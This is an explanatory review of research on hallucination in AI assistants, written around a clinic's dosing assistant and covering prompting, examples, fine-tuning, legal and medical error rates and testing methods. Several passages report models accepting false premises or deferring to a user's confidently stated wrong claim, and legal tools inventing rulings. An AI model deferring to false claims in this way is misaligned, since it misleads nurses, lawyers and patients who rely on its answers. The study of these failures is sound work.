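In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's own account of the results, Dora (2025) suggests that a short answer leaves no room to point out a false assumption, explain it and give the right information. Another possible reason, based on Moon's test, is that models abstain less often when asked to be brief. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt with a target of 0.75 lowered abstention from 20% to 9%. Moon had also fine-tuned one model to abstain when its confidence was too low, and at that target it answered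 only 1% of questions. Adding the same sentence raised this to more than 93%, which undid nearly all of the training.

These results don't mean that long answers are safer in general, since each extra claim could be wrong. Phare also tested models that did not reason before answering, using questions designed to mislead and no document to answer from. The clinic could ask for two-sentence answers but allow longer ones when the question contains a mistake to correct, then test whether that helps.

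### Questions that contain a mistake

Some models are less likely to correct a false claim when the user sounds confident. For example, a nurse may ask, "I'm sure the guideline says 10 mg for patients over 80, so when do I increase it?" when the guideline says 2.5 mg. Phare gave models the same false claim in an unsure tone ("Could it be true that..."), a confident one and a very confident one ("I firmly believe that..."). Confidence made a significant difference in 10 of the 17 models and reduced correct rebuttals by up to 15%. GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 27B were among the most affected, while Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 Maverick were much less affected, according to The Decoder.

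Newer models have only partly solved this problem. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that reasoning models were better than other models at rejecting a false claim put to them directly, but no better when the question merely assumed something false. The clinic can tell its assistant to check the question against the guideline first, but it should test that instruction with deliberately mistaken questions. It can also ask nurses to write "What is the starting dose?" without including the dose they remember.

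### Quotations and expert roles

Telling the assistant to quote the passage it relied on may keep the answer closer to the text. It also gives nurses exact words to look up in the guideline, but models can invent quotations or take real ones out of context, so having those words helps only if someone checks them against the guideline.

An expert role, such as "You are a senior cardiologist", adds no medical facts to the context window. It can change the vocabulary, level of detail and tone, which may suit the nurses better. There is little reason to expect it to make doses more accurate, and a more authoritative tone could make errors harder to notice. If the clinic wants the role for its style, it should run the same questions with and without the role.

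### Rewording and long conversations

Small changes in wording can shift errors from one question to another. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that many questions a model had got wrong under every wording were, once it had retrieval, answered correctly under some wordings and wrongly under others. The search also returned different documents for paraphrases of the same question. A new instruction that fixes the errors a builder noticed may therefore cause others, so the builder should rerun all the test questions after each change.

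Prompting advice also doesn't transfer reliably between models. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* reports that better prompts, especially ones that ask for step-by-step reasoning, reduced hallucination in some models but not all. In the *PrismRAG* test, removing the detailed reasoning steps from the original prompt raised the share of wrong answers only from 18.4% to 19.6%.

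It is less clear whether instructions weaken as a conversation grows. Phare's hallucination tests used single questions, so they didn't measure this. In Liu's test, a disclosed risk lost its influence as unrelated text accumulated, which suggests that instructions might weaken too. If so, nurses would get more reliable answers by starting a new chat for each patient, which takes almost no effort.

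## Do example data make answers more reliable?

Examples mainly shape the form of an answer and improve its factual accuracy only indirectly. A few sample answers can show the clinic's assistant how to cite a section and when to reply "not in the guideline". The only facts they add are the ones they contain, and the model may copy those into answers where they don't belong.

There is also much less evidence on how examples affect reliability than on how documents do. Vollmer and colleagues counted hallucinations in the same models' answers with and without the cancer guideline, but researchers studying examples have mostly measured how well models sort texts, write code or refuse questions.

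### What a model takes from examples

Learning from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. Examples can show the model where one category ends and another begins, how much detail to give and what format to use, according to *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026).

Examples can help even when their answers are wrong. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested 12 models, including GPT-3, by giving them 16 examples of tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones from the possible answers, so that a positive review might be marked "negative", performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all models. When they replaced the sample texts with unrelated ones, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in several models. The models had apparently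 learned what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to set them out, but little about which answer belonged to which text.

A wrong dose in an example could still cause harm. Min and colleagues tested only classification and multiple-choice questions, in which the model picks from a fixed list. The clinic's assistant has to write the dose itself, and ClashEval showed that models often adopt false figures from text in the context window.

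Some newer models also learn a procedure from the prompt, while others copy the nearest example. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with made-up words in *From Copying to Composition*. In one prompt, they explained that "big" adds the ending *-or*, "one" adds *-um* and "many" adds *-nak*. They showed that "big one zud" becomes *zud-or-um*, then asked for "big many wug". Applying the rule gives *wug-or-nak*, while copying the ending of the nearest example gives *wug-or-um*. Of 17 open models, eight clearly favoured the correct form, six favoured the copy and three were in between. Size did not determine the result, since a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters copied and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion applied the rule.

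Adding more examples doesn't always help. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered 76% of one set of multiple-choice questions correctly with 256 examples and 73% with 512. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B reached about 65% on the same set, but only 23% on trivia questions, even with 1,024 examples. This is probably because the trivia questions required the model to produce the fact itself, and examples rarely contain the answer to a new question.

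### Examples of when to abstain

Builders may get the most from examples by including a question that the model should decline. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) gave three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model five examples, one of which was unanswerable. They tested the models on general questions, many with missing information, such as a problem that asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. The table shows results without and with the examples.

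| Model | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.4% → 59.2% | 18.8% → 23.2% | 48.8% → 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2% → 45.9% | 12.7% → 12.5% | 62.4% → 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 56.9% → 66.2% | 11.5% → 15.0% | 71.9% → 70.8% |

The same five examples can help one model and harm another from the same family. If one in ten of a nurse's questions had no answer, then at these rates the 32B model would give about 31 fewer wrong answers and about 10 fewer right ones per 1,000 questions with the examples, which is a good trade-off for a clinic. The 7B model would give about 35 more wrong answers and 32 fewer right ones.

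Even in the 7B model, which refused no more often with the examples, explanations of what was missing became much better. The share of unanswerable questions that it both refused and correctly explained rose from 2.3% to 36.7%.

A model that refuses more often does not necessarily refuse the questions it would get wrong. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* measures how closely a model's refusals track its errors. The researchers made models more or less cautious by changing both the wording of the prompt and the number of unanswered examples in it. In all five models with published comparisons, the refusal rate changed several times as much as this measure did. Because the wording and examples changed together, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

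None of these questions concerned an uploaded file, so examples may have a larger or smaller effect when the gap is in a guideline.

### Choosing examples that resemble the question

Developers can store a large pool of examples and have software pick the ones most similar to each new question. In *BanglaForge* (2025), a system that writes computer code from instructions in Bengali, 69.3% of programs worked without examples, 94.2% with fixed examples and 95.5% with similar ones. Fixed examples gave nearly all the benefit, which is convenient for people who build assistants without code, since the examples in their instructions are the same for every question.

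Some papers call this method RAG, although the retrieved examples contain no evidence about the question. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses "RAG" to mean adding the five most similar examples from a pool of 100 to 300. A good result for RAG in such a paper doesn't show whether uploading a guideline reduces fabrication.

*Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* warns that a set of examples that closely matches the question may leave out a category the answer needs. *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning* (2026) got better results by balancing similarity with variety, though its task was to identify relationships between names in a text.

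Reusing an assistant's earlier answers as examples adds a further risk, because some may contain hallucinations. *Query Suggestion for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Dynamic In-Context Learning* (2026) limits their effect by comparing several similar examples and taking an approximate majority vote on whether the question is answerable. The clinic needs only a handful of examples, so someone can check each one against the guideline instead.

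### How examples mislead

A model may copy a name or figure from an example into a real answer. *Z-ICL* (2022) describes a "copying effect", in which a model repeats the label of the example most like the question. When one example was identical to the question, models usually copied its label, whether or not it was correct. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (2024) describes a model that is asked to count the vowels in "Florida" and answers 1 or 2 instead of 3 because those numbers appear in the examples.

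Models can also copy longer passages. In *IdeaAnchor* (2026), which trains models to propose research ideas, a model copied freely from its reference material when the prompt had no tags or instructions to prevent this. Reducing the material to single keywords stopped the copying but left too little content for adequate proposals. These tasks show that copying happens, but they don't measure how often a clinic's assistant would copy a dose.

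If the examples are uploaded as a file, the assistant may also cite them as evidence. Suppose the clinic uploads sample questions and answers alongside its guideline, and one answer gives an imaginary patient 5 mg of ramipril. A nurse's question about a real patient may resemble the sample question more closely than it resembles any sentence in the guideline. The search could then return the sample, and the assistant could cite it. Keeping the examples in the instructions, as OpenAI advises, avoids this.

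Examples that always give an answer may also make a model less likely to decline to answer. The clearest evidence comes from training rather than prompting. Liang and colleagues' 3B model refused 9.4% of unanswerable questions before any of their training, 68.1% after the full training, and only 4.4% after training without unanswerable cases.

### A good and a bad set

The clinic's prompt could begin: "Answer only from the passages. Cite the section. If they do not cover something, write 'not in the guideline'. The examples show the form of an answer and are not evidence." Three examples might follow. In the bad set, they are about ramipril and include no passage. In the good set, they are about an invented drug, examplol, and each includes the passage "9.1 Start examplol at 11 mg, or 7 mg over age 80."

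| Question in the example | Answer in the bad set | Answer in the good set |
|---|---|---|
| What is the starting dose at age 84? | 5 mg | 7 mg (section 9.1) |
| What is the starting dose at age 50, and when do I recheck potassium? | 5 mg, and recheck after two weeks | 11 mg (section 9.1). Potassium checks: not in the guideline. |
| Can the patient drink alcohol? | Yes, in moderation | Not in the guideline. |

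The bad example set repeats a plausible dose, which is wrong for the 84-year-old, and answers every question without a source. If the search failed, the assistant could copy "5 mg" and nobody would notice. A nurse would be more likely to question 11 mg.

The good set also uses one passage for three questions with different answers, so the model can't succeed by repeating the previous answer. *Contrast Matters* (2026) supports this kind of variety, though its evidence comes from fine-tuning. Models trained with only similar examples in the prompt copied more blindly than models trained with contrasting ones.

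Using an invented drug may lower the assistant's performance, since earlier research cited in *Gradual Learning* (2024) found that examples built on unfamiliar facts can do so. Here the passage supplies everything the example needs, which should limit the problem. The clinic might also add more answered questions, since Liang and colleagues got the best balance with one unanswerable example in five.

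### Fine-tuning on new facts

A builder might fine-tune the model on the guideline, hoping that it will no longer have to search. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when training examples contain facts that are new to the model. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times, with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

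The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it already knew. It learned new facts much more slowly than it adapted to familiar ones, and its test accuracy fell as it learned them. The researchers summarised the pattern in a formula, where *k* and *u* are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, as shares of the whole training set:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × *k* − 8.3 × *u*

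If half the training examples contain new facts, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4 points (8.3 × 0.5). Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Stopping the training early, before the model had learned most of the new facts, avoided nearly all of this drop.

Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" helped far more. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 1,000 questions, that is 363 right and 224 wrong, compared with 430 right and 570 wrong when it answered everything.

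### Why new facts damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues tested a single model, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. When the models were fine-tuned on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, their accuracy on other facts they had known well fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. Training on known facts alone did not cause this drop.

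The two papers explain the damage differently. The earlier one suggests that the model learns a habit of giving answers it has no basis for. Kaplan and colleagues' results favour interference between similar facts as the main cause. They found that new facts about invented names resembling real ones did more damage as their number grew, while even a million facts about random codes did almost none. If the habit were the whole cause, both kinds of facts should do similar harm. Learning that the made-up town of Bergadena is in Greece, for example, led to errors about real cities such as Milan. The benefit of "I don't know" labels fits either explanation, because the labels both discourage guessing and remove the new facts.

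Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss to about 2 points by penalising the model for drifting from its own earlier answers, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Ordinary fine-tuning services may not offer this method. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler precaution, tested on models trained on invented biographies. When all the training facts of one type, such as people's university subjects, were new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Adding a small amount of known material late in training greatly reduced this drop.

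### Fine-tuning for longer answers

Most of these experiments used short answers, while a customised assistant often writes paragraphs. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on longer responses and varied the share of claims in them that were already part of the model's knowledge. They then prompted it to write 500 short biographies without giving it any documents.

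| Known claims in training | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Training on examples in which the model already knew all the claims, rather than half of them, reduced unsupported claims in its answers from about 6,500 to 2,500, but also reduced supported claims by more than a third. All three training sets contained 302 refusals, but the model refused often only when the other responses stayed within what it knew. Adding a few refusals to a training set may therefore achieve little if the remaining answers contain unfamiliar facts.

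*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared models fine-tuned on scientific publications with the general models they came from. The specialist models were less reliable overall and worded their claims more assertively. Every specialist model was worse than its general counterpart at citing real publications, but factual precision improved in some model families and declined in others. The automatic fact-checkers agreed only modestly with experts, and the models differed in more than the facts they had been trained on.

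The guideline's facts belong in a document, which the clinic can also replace when a new edition appears. Fine-tuning is better suited to teaching a consistent style or format. It can also teach a model to abstain, but this behaviour can be fragile. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to answer "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When the researchers left that instruction out of the test prompts, the model handled none of the unanswerable questions correctly. A clinic that fine-tunes its assistant to abstain should therefore keep the instruction in the prompt.

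## Are these assistants less reliable in high-stakes uses?

High stakes don't in themselves make an assistant wrong more often. Error rates depend more on how complicated the text is, how well the model's training covered the subject and whether the assistant has the right document. But legal and medical questions often depend on exceptions, dates and local rules, which current assistants handle less well, and a wrong answer can do serious harm.

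### Error rates and harm

Suppose the clinic also uses its assistant to draft a staff newsletter from meeting notes, and one in five drafts contains an error, compared with one in 50 answers about doses. If a wrong dose does 100 times as much harm on average as a newsletter error, the expected harm is 0.02 × 100 = 2 units per dose answer and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 units per draft. A dose answer therefore has ten times the expected harm of a draft, even though it is one-tenth as likely to contain an error.

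Errors within a single use also vary in how harmful they are. Qin, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, counted errors and graded their severity. In August 2025, they asked four public chatbots 108 questions about heart failure without supplying a guideline. Two reviewers looked for clinically meaningful statements that contradicted the evidence, lacked support or could mislead patients. They found such statements in 6 of DeepSeek's 108 answers (5.6%), 8 of ChatGPT's, 10 of Copilot's and 16 of Perplexity's (14.8%).

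The reviewers called an error moderate if it could plausibly affect how a patient takes medicine or seeks care, and high if it could encourage unsafe action or delay emergency treatment. They rated all 40 faulty answers low or moderate. None of the 432 answers contained a high-severity error, but the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 0.7%. Nearly half of the questions asked for basic knowledge, such as the causes of heart failure, and answers to these are less likely to be dangerous than answers about treatment.

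A text can also have a high hallucination rate and do little harm. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports that an automated check of cancer research summaries found hallucination rates of 40.6% for plain-language summaries by human experts and 9.6% for scientific summaries by language models. The two sets came from different collections, and the experts had probably added background for lay readers, which the check counted as unsupported.

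### Comparisons within one test

Studies of law and medicine use different questions, models and definitions, so their error rates can't show which subject is harder. A test that uses the same method for every subject allows a better comparison.

In Vectara's summarising test, hallucination rates were higher for complex articles, but complex articles are not necessarily high-stakes. Vectara's example of a complex text is a chip manual, and its example of a simple one is a news article about panic attacks. A mistake about panic attacks would harm most readers more. Rates also varied by subject, but Vectara does not discuss whether law and medicine did worse than sport, and articles on different subjects may differ in length and complexity.

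Artificial Analysis divides its closed-book test, AA-Omniscience, into six fields, including law and health. However, it rates models against each other within each field, so the results show which model does best on law questions but not whether models do worse on law questions than on software questions.

Clearer evidence comes from tests that keep the stakes the same and change something else. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a test in which Curran and colleagues gave three models from 2024 the same legal scenarios set in different cities. The hallucination rate was 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney, and reached 100% for some local laws. The models had probably seen much more American law in training. Another study that LLRX covers, *Large Legal Fictions*, found that models hallucinated least about cases from the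 US Supreme Court, whose decisions affect the most people, and most about details of district court cases.

The choice of document can make an even larger difference. Cymbler and colleagues chose a set of French tax questions because the law behind them had changed. Models were nearly always right when given the correct version of the law and nearly always wrong when given only the current one, although the subject and the stakes were the same.

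Low stakes don't guarantee reliability either, as the models' frequent guesses about a video game in the test by Thakur and colleagues show.

High-stakes questions tend to combine several difficulties. "What is the starting dose of ramipril?" has a one-line answer, but "What should I give an 84-year-old with kidney disease who already takes a diuretic?" requires a dose, the exceptions to it and perhaps advice that the guideline doesn't contain. Nurses also have more reason to ask about unusual patients, because they already know what to do for ordinary ones. If the clinic tests its assistant only on routine questions, it will probably underestimate the error rate in use.

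### Legal research tools in 2024

Lawyers were among the first professionals to buy assistants that search documents before answering. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free* (2025), comparing three commercial tools with GPT-4. They asked 202 questions about American law between March and May 2024 and checked the responses by hand. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly cited a source as support.

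Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in just over one in six responses, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in one in three. The rate for GPT-4 was 43%, according to LLRX. But Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by its publisher's own lawyers, gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. Nearly half of its direct answers contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. An assistant that searches a small collection of documents can therefore look safer than it is, because it often doesn't answer.

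Magesh and colleagues report that the rate was only slightly higher for questions about particular courts or recent changes in the law than for general legal research. The tools did best on questions with a mistaken premise, but they sometimes failed on these too. In a trial question left out of the results, the researchers asked why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, the case that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States. She had in fact joined the majority, but Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise and said her dissent was about imported copies of copyrighted works.

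A lawyer who checked only that the cited cases exist would miss many of the errors. Westlaw sometimes stated the opposite of what a court had decided, or presented one side's argument as the court's ruling. It also answered that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which a state court has no power to do.

Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Among direct answers, the hallucination rate was 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. If every word carried the same risk, Lexis+ AI's rate would rise to about 31% with answers as long as Westlaw's, so length would explain less than half of the difference.

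Legal research is hard to do with a search that looks for similar wording. The search may find a decision that matches the question perfectly but has been overturned, and whether a ruling applies depends on which court made it, where and when. The answer may also be spread over several decisions, or no court may have settled the question. The clinic's guideline avoids most of these problems because its writers have already weighed the evidence and written a recommendation.

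Tools improved over the following year. LLRX reports that in a July 2025 test by the company Vals AI, legal research products answered 78% to 81% of questions accurately, ChatGPT with web search answered 80%, and lawyers averaged 69%. Accuracy fell by 14 percentage points on questions that required comparing the law across US states.

### Students with and without AI

The studies described so far check what a tool writes, but a lawyer normally edits it before anyone relies on it. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) examined the finished work. In a randomised trial, 127 law students completed six realistic assignments, such as a client email and a contract. According to Michigan Law (2025), each student did two assignments without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, a tool that searches legal sources.

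vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) reports 11 hallucinations in the work done with o1-preview, 3 in the work done with Vincent AI and 4 in the work done without AI. If every student finished, each total covers 254 assignments, which gives about 4.3, 1.2 and 1.6 hallucinations per 100 assignments.

vLex, which makes Vincent AI, promotes this result as showing that its tool hallucinates less than people do. But a difference of one hallucination in roughly 500 assignments shows nothing of the kind, and even the difference between 11 and 4 could be due to chance. The result does suggest that a tool which searches legal sources needn't add many hallucinations to work that a person finishes.

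LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that both tools improved the quality of work in four of the six assignments. o1-preview improved it more, despite producing more hallucinations, and also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments. The evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed, except that o1-preview made students' work more accurate in an assignment where they analysed a single supplied document. Of the six assignments, this is the closest to asking a customised assistant about an uploaded file.

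### Legal work in late 2026

The best current models rarely make serious false statements in legal work based on supplied documents. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* separates material hallucinations, which would mislead a reader on a substantive point, from minor ones, which are unlikely to affect the legal interpretation. One sample task is to review 19 files from a company takeover and report which contracts restrict a change of ownership. Three LLM judges check the work against a list of criteria, and it earns credit only if it meets every criterion and contains no material hallucination.

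| Model (highest setting) | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Qwen4 Max | 91.2% | 0.36 | 9.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Astra for Law, the best model for this kind of work, averaged one material hallucination in about 30 tasks, so hallucinations explain very little of its low score. It mostly lost credit for incomplete work that missed a few criteria. If a task had 27 criteria and the model had an independent 94.4% chance of meeting each, it would meet all of them only 21% of the time (0.944²⁷).

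Muse Spark met the most criteria of the five models but averaged 56 times as many material hallucinations as Astra for Law. A law firm that chose a model only by its coverage of the required points would have picked the one most likely to mislead its clients. All five models did the same legal work, so stakes alone don't determine the error rate.

### People without a lawyer

Reliability can depend as much on who is asking as on the subject. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that legal benchmarks use questions in which experts have already put the relevant facts in order and removed the rest. People without lawyers may bury the important fact in a long story, leave it out or start from a mistaken idea of the law. In American state courts, about three quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed each year involve at least one person without a lawyer.

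Lou and Shin gave three small OpenAI models 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams, first as written and then with added typing errors or irrelevant sentences about scenery. Accuracy generally fell. The test is small and the models are old, so the results don't show how much accuracy a current assistant would lose. Untrained users are also less likely to notice a wrong answer, which increases the harm from each error.

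Likewise, an error rate that the clinic measured with nurses' questions would not carry over to a version for patients, even with the same guideline, instructions and model. The clinic would need to measure it again with patients' own questions.

### Summaries of hospital records

Hospitals use assistants to summarise patients' records, which may contain hundreds of notes written over many years. In September 2026, Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* described a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues about one such tool, Epic IP Insights, in a group of seven hospitals. The 12% in the headline is the share of claims that were hallucinated, not the share of summaries that contained a hallucination.

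An AI system built for the study split each summary into single factual claims and checked them. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 claims in 671 summaries, an average of about seven flagged claims out of 60 per summary. The share of summaries with at least one flagged claim must therefore be far higher than 12%, unless nearly all the flagged claims were in a few summaries.

The checker was tested on only 295 claims from five summaries. It agreed with physicians on 96.95% of them and disagreed on 9. If it wrongly flagged 3% of all claims, the true rate would be closer to 9% than 12%. Yesil Science calls the flagged claims fabricated but doesn't give the preprint's definition of a hallucination, so some may be true statements that the checker could not trace to the record.

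The tool also used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Some of the unused notes probably repeated the same information, but a summary can leave out an allergy even if every sentence in it is true, and the 12% doesn't measure such omissions. Only 37.9% of 385 pairs of regenerated summaries matched in meaning, so two doctors could read different accounts of the same patient.

Stanford's hospitals built an assistant, ChatEHR, which places a patient's record in a model's context window. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) examined 719 summaries that ChatEHR wrote for clinicians between September and December 2025. They counted a statement as a hallucination if the record did not support it and as an inaccuracy if the record contradicted it. The average summary had 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies. Common errors in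 an earlier pilot included events in the wrong order, confused laboratory values and actions credited to the wrong person.

Half of the summaries contained at least two such errors, although many of the errors may have been trivial. The other half contained one or none, compared with only about 32% if the errors had been scattered at random, so the errors must have been concentrated in some summaries. If a hospital could identify these summaries in advance, perhaps by the length of the record, it could check them more carefully.

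Shah and colleagues found about two unsupported or contradicted claims per summary, and Bodanki and colleagues found about seven flagged claims. The teams used different checkers and the summaries may have differed in length, so these counts don't show how much Stanford's tool differs from the other in reliability.

In ChatEHR, 72.6% of clinicians' ratings for summaries of a patient's history were positive, compared with 95.6% for the narrower task of identifying obstacles to sending a patient home. Only about 5% of users gave feedback, and a positive rating doesn't prove that an answer was accurate.

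High stakes also make a correct answer more valuable. One ChatEHR user described a tumour that doctors could not identify after almost 70 laboratory stains. The assistant found an earlier diagnosis from another hospital, which led to a definite answer. A hospital that rejected the tool because of its errors would lose such benefits.

Doctors also make mistakes in summaries, so the fairest comparison is with their work. In a pilot at NYU Langone with 100 hospital admissions, senior physicians flagged more inaccuracies in summaries that began as AI drafts than in those that physicians wrote, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports on another study, which covered 384 patients leaving hospital. Physicians used AI-generated text in their final note 57% of the time,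 and the main concern was missing details.

### Advice on cancer treatment

An answer can contain no invented facts and still be unfit for use. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* (Zhai, Bar and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems on 50 scenarios about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Three specialists judged each answer without knowing which system wrote it.

| System | Ratings that reported invented information | Ratings of "ready to use without editing" |
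|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| HopeAI | 5.3% | 25.3% |
| Myelo | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.0% | 2.7% |

The specialists reported invented information least often in o1-preview's answers, but they would have used only 6% of those answers unedited. Missing information was probably a common reason, since all the systems except HopeAI scored between 29% and 36% for comprehensiveness.

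HopeAI's result calls for some caution because one of the paper's authors works for the company that makes HopeAI. The specialists also disagreed, in 64% of the scenarios, about whether its answers were ready to use. The paper dates all the answers to June 2024 but gives September 2024 as o1-preview's release date, so at least one of these dates must be wrong. All five systems are now old, so their rates shouldn't be applied to current models.

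### Rates and harms side by side

In news work, the harm from an error often depends on how many people read it. An invented quotation is easy to correct in a reporter's notes but may damage someone's reputation once published. The news figure in the table below comes from the newsroom test by Hagar and colleagues, who considered few of the errors alarming.

The table lists some of these rates alongside the worst harm an uncorrected error could plausibly cause. The harms are judgements about each use, and none of these studies observed them. The rates count different things, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean a less reliable assistant.

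| Use | Measured rate | What was counted | Worst plausible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a video game | About 44% | Unanswerable questions that models answered anyway | A player wastes an evening |
| News research with uploaded documents, 2025 | 30% | Answers with at least one error | A newspaper publishes a damaging false claim |
| Past French tax figures, with the right version of the law | 1.7% | Wrong answers | A taxpayer pays the wrong amount and a penalty |
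| Commercial legal research tools, 2024 | 17% to 33% | Responses with false information or a false claim of support | A client loses a case that better advice would have won |
| Legal work from supplied documents, late 2026 | 0.03 to 1.68 per task | Material hallucinations by the five models above | A company signs a ruinous contract |
| Heart failure questions to public chatbots, 2025 | 5.6% to 14.8% | Answers with a clinically meaningful false, unsupported or misleading statement | A patient delays emergency care and dies |
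| Hospital record summaries, Epic IP Insights | 11.8% | Single claims flagged by an automated checker | A doctor gives a drug to which the patient is allergic |
| Hospital record summaries, ChatEHR, 2025 | 2.33 per summary | Claims that the record did not support or contradicted | A doctor treats a patient on the basis of a wrong test result |
| Myeloma treatment advice, 2024 systems | 3.3% to 10% | Specialists' ratings that reported invented information | A patient receives the wrong cancer treatment |

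## How can you measure the error rate of one particular assistant?

The clinic can measure its assistant's error rate by asking it a sample of real questions from nurses and comparing each answer with a correct one written in advance. About 100 questions are enough to tell an error rate of 2% from one of 20%, but not from one of 4%.

### Choosing the questions

Most of the test should be a random sample of real questions. If nurses already use the assistant, the clinic can draw the sample from its chat logs after removing patients' details. If they don't, the clinic can spend two weeks collecting the questions they ask senior colleagues. Questions made up by the builder are a poor substitute, because someone who writes them with the guideline open will mostly ask questions that it clearly covers and use its wording.

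A random sample may contain few of the questions on which assistants tend to fail, so the clinic should add some deliberately.

| Kind of question | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Subject missing from the guideline | What did the Halvorsen trial find? | Not in the guideline |
| Detail missing from the guideline | How many home readings a day does the guideline require? (It gives no number) | Not in the guideline |
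| Mistaken premise | The guideline starts patients over 80 on 10 mg of ramipril, so when do I increase it? | The starting dose is 2.5 mg, followed by the advice on increasing it |
| Similar records | What is the starting dose of lisinopril? (The ramipril table is on the same page) | The lisinopril dose |

Someone who knows the subject should write a reference answer to every question before seeing any of the assistant's answers. Two reviewers did this independently for Vollmer and colleagues and settled their differences with a senior consultant. The clinic's reference answers should also list the warnings an answer must include, so graders notice omissions. Where the guideline is out of date, the reference answer should give the current advice.

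### Running the test

The test should use the same product, files and instructions that the nurses use. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), guidance from government testing bodies, advises evaluators to match real conditions of use as far as practical. The clinic should ask each question in a new chat. In a ChatGPT project, it should also make sure that one test run can't draw on the answers from another.

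The clinic should ask each question several times, because answers vary. In Roig's test, Qwen3 235B fabricated answers to 24.0% of the probes on one server and 21.6% on another with the same hardware. Both runs used temperature zero, which many people expect to make answers identical.

### Grading the answers

Graders should record what kind of error each wrong answer contains and what a nurse might do if they believed it. They also need to agree on which errors count. For *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), 11 people, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, graded summaries by ten models. The graders called an unsupported addition "benign" if it was reasonable and readers would accept it, "questionable" if people might disagree about whether it was an error at all, and "unwanted" if it was clearly an error and not benign.

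GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 39% when only unwanted additions were counted and 66% when all three kinds of hallucination were counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 49% to 84%, which moved it from fourth place to seventh. These rates are much higher than normal because the researchers chose summaries on which automatic detectors had disagreed.

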